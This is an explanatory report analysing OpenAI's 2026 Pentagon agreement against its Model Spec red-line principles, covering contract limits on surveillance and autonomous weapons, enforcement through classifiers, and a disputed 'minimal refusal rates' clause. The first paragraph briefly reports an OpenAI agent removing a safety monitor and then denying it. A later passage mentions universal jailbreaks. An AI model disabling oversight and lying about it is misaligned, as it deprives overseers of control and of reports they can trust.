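A week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, behaviour that the section on oversight would clearly forbid. Constantin mentions the incident in reporting on the new version but does not present it as the cause. OpenAI attributes the revision to the growing capability of its models in general, and a rewrite of this size probably took longer than a week.

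## Does the Pentagon agreement keep to the principles, and what do critics say?

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon appears to allow mass surveillance of people outside the United States, which the red-line principles rule out. This conflict between the two texts does not show that the Pentagon has used OpenAI's models in this way. Most critics of the agreement instead question whether it really prevents surveillance of Americans and the use of autonomous weapons.

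### How the agreement came about

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to put the companies' models on its classified networks and use them for any lawful purpose.

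The Pentagon had already sought the same freedom for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, its programme that gives military staff access to AI tools. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the phrase "all lawful uses" meant OpenAI could not add its own restrictions. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment before announcing it on 9 February.

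Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes a New York Times account of how the talks ended. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). But it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use them on unclassified commercial data about Americans, such as location and web-browsing records. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wanted to keep that option.

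On 27 February the Pentagon announced that it would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a step that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* calls unprecedented against an American company. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon a few hours later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government was willing to write the company's "red lines" into the contract.

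### The limits and the contract wording

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits on what the Pentagon may do with its technology:

- no mass domestic surveillance
- no directing of autonomous weapons systems
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems

The contract passages that OpenAI published are weaker than this list. They begin by allowing use "for all lawful purposes". They bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban on other high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where the same rules require a human's approval. On surveillance, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law. The contract therefore mostly required the Pentagon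 to obey rules that already bound it.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that this wording left "legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reports. Altman went back to Michael, and on 2 March OpenAI published two more clauses. The first provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". (US persons include permanent residents and American companies.) The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, even with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement.

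The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios published *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the original announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The new clauses are an improvement. They deal with commercial data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks had failed, and they drop the word "mass", so they would also cover spying on a single American.

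| Subject | Red-line principles | Pentagon limits | Published contract wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons |
| Autonomous weapons | Not named | No directing them | No directing them independently where law or policy requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Not named | None | None for which law or policy requires human approval |
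| Scope | All deployments | Work with the Pentagon | The classified deployment |

### Mass surveillance abroad

Suppose an American army unit overseas obtains the phone messages of everyone in a foreign city of two million people. It then has an OpenAI model sort the residents by their attitude to American troops.

The contract would probably allow this. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, says that US law permits mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries. The search is not domestic, and the residents are not US persons. The contract also refers to directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, but looking for hostile residents would presumably qualify. Excluding the intelligence agencies keeps the NSA from running the search, but does not obviously stop an ordinary army unit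 from doing so. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the Pentagon run such tasks for it.

The harm principle supports the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI's ban on mass surveillance also protects foreigners and has no exception for classified networks or lawful programmes. On a plain reading, OpenAI would break its promise if it knowingly supported the search.

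OpenAI could reply that gathering intelligence in a war zone is not what it meant by "mass surveillance", a term the Model Spec does not define. That reply would be fairly convincing if the unit were searching for a bomb-maker's few contacts, but it is much less convincing when the unit is rating two million people for loyalty.

OpenAI's safety systems might also block the search. OpenAI says the systems it runs for the Pentagon include the three limits "and others", so they may contain a ban on mass surveillance abroad that the contract lacks. But it has not said that they do, and its published answers about surveillance cover only US persons. Similar wording in OpenAI's usage policies for national security customers suggests that it chose "domestic" deliberately.

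### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon limits are more explicit about weapons than the red-line principles are. If an OpenAI model selected a drone's targets on its own and steered the drone to them, that would clearly violate the second limit, but only arguably the harm principle.

The contract wording removes much of this advantage because it defers to the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09. The directive requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Astral Codex Ten objects that the directive does not define "appropriate" and that the Pentagon can rewrite it.

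OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the clause on lawful purposes has no date either. The expert the blog's readers consulted doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Unpublished parts of the contract may specify the date more clearly.

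OpenAI also argues that its models will run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The blog's readers answer that an AI in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot can. This seems right in principle, so running models only in the cloud does not rule out such weapons. It probably does make the models less useful for them, though, because an enemy can jam a remote link.

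Laperruque also worries that human approval could exist only on paper. He cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing each AI-generated target. If an OpenAI model drew up a target list and an officer approved every name within seconds, the Pentagon could say that the model had not directed any weapon independently.

### Surveillance of Americans

The most common objection to the agreement is that mass surveillance can be lawful. Laperruque points out that the US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one provision of FISA. Military agencies also buy personal data from brokers. Transformer notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys bulk smartphone location data and does not believe it needs a warrant.

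AI makes such purchases more dangerous. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten argues that cost used to be the strongest protection, since no agency could read every message in a large database to find out who supported a dissident. A model could do this, and could also score each citizen's presumed loyalty.

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, initially told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) calls this false and cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the practice. The mistake weakens OpenAI's case, which relied heavily on existing law as a safeguard.

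The March clauses partly address the objection, because they cover the use of commercial data as well as its purchase. Laperruque welcomes this and calls the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful. He is less satisfied with the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Agencies usually say they collect Americans' data incidentally, while looking for something else. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

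Laperruque also warns that the government has long taken "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On that reading, the Pentagon could have a model build profiles of Americans from stored records without this counting as surveillance. The clause's ban on "tracking" and "monitoring" might still prevent this, but the laws the contract cites generally do not define those words.

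### Whether OpenAI can enforce the limits

OpenAI's best reply is that it does not rely only on the contract's wording. It says it has "full discretion" over its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that check how people are using a model). It will not give the Pentagon models without guardrails, and its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers will be involved. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. These measures could work even where the law is permissive. For example, a classifier could block a request to rate citizens' loyalty even if a government lawyer had approved it.

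It is unclear, however, whether the contract allows OpenAI to block a lawful request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked one, and says the answer depends on unpublished language. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, has suggested that the technical safeguards can block some lawful uses. The Astral Codex Ten post that reports this says it is strange that OpenAI has not given such an important power more emphasis or published the clause that grants it.

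Much of the disagreement depends on whether OpenAI may block lawful requests. If it may, it can enforce both the Pentagon limits and the Model Spec's broader ban on mass surveillance. If it may not, the contract permits anything not barred by the law or the few specific prohibitions, including the search of the foreign city.

OpenAI would also need to use the power effectively. Transformer cites researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who said they could find universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's safeguards, for every AI system. The expert behind the Astral Codex Ten post doubted that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's staff play a meaningful part in sensitive work. Altman told employees that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, would have ultimate authority over how the department used the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. After what happened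 to Anthropic, OpenAI has reason to fear retaliation if it ends the contract or insists on a safeguard that the Pentagon dislikes.

### The unpublished contract

Outsiders cannot resolve these questions because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. Mulligan promised a fuller explanation, then told a critic she did not feel obliged to share the wording. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only publishing the contract would settle the matter. He thought either OpenAI knew its limits were empty or the two sides understood the contract differently.

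Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the army, went further, saying he did not believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson has an interest here, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Neither fact resolves the complaint about secrecy. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep technical details of a classified system private, but those reasons do not obviously extend to the clauses on forbidden uses.

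In September 2026, The Intercept released more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of them, labelled "P00003", is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract and calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 three weeks before it announced the Pentagon limits.

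OpenAI says the released text is an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the phrase. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. This evidence does not show whether the clause ever took effect.

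Even if it did, the phrase alone would not prove that OpenAI had broken a red-line principle. Soldiers have legitimate questions that a consumer chatbot might refuse, such as how large an explosion a bridge can withstand. A model could answer these and still refuse to help with persecution or mass surveillance, so whether OpenAI had broken a principle would depend on which refusals remain. The clause would be harder to reconcile with OpenAI's February statement that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

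OpenAI's work with the Pentagon has also expanded beyond the classified networks. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI's October revision of the Model Spec did not resolve the mismatch over mass surveillance abroad.

### Commentary on the principles themselves

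Few commentators name the red-line principles. Laperruque, Transformer, Astral Codex Ten's guest authors and The Intercept's March article criticize the Pentagon agreement without mentioning the Model Spec. Their arguments are relevant to whether OpenAI can keep its promises to the public, but they are not objections to the principles.

Mowshowitz names the principles in his November 2026 review, but only to say that they have not changed. He views the Model Spec favourably overall, calling the previous version "a solid document with many strong details", but does not discuss whether OpenAI's military work is consistent with it. OpenAI's announcement of the agreement does not mention the principles or explain why the agreement's limit on mass surveillance is narrower than the Model Spec's.
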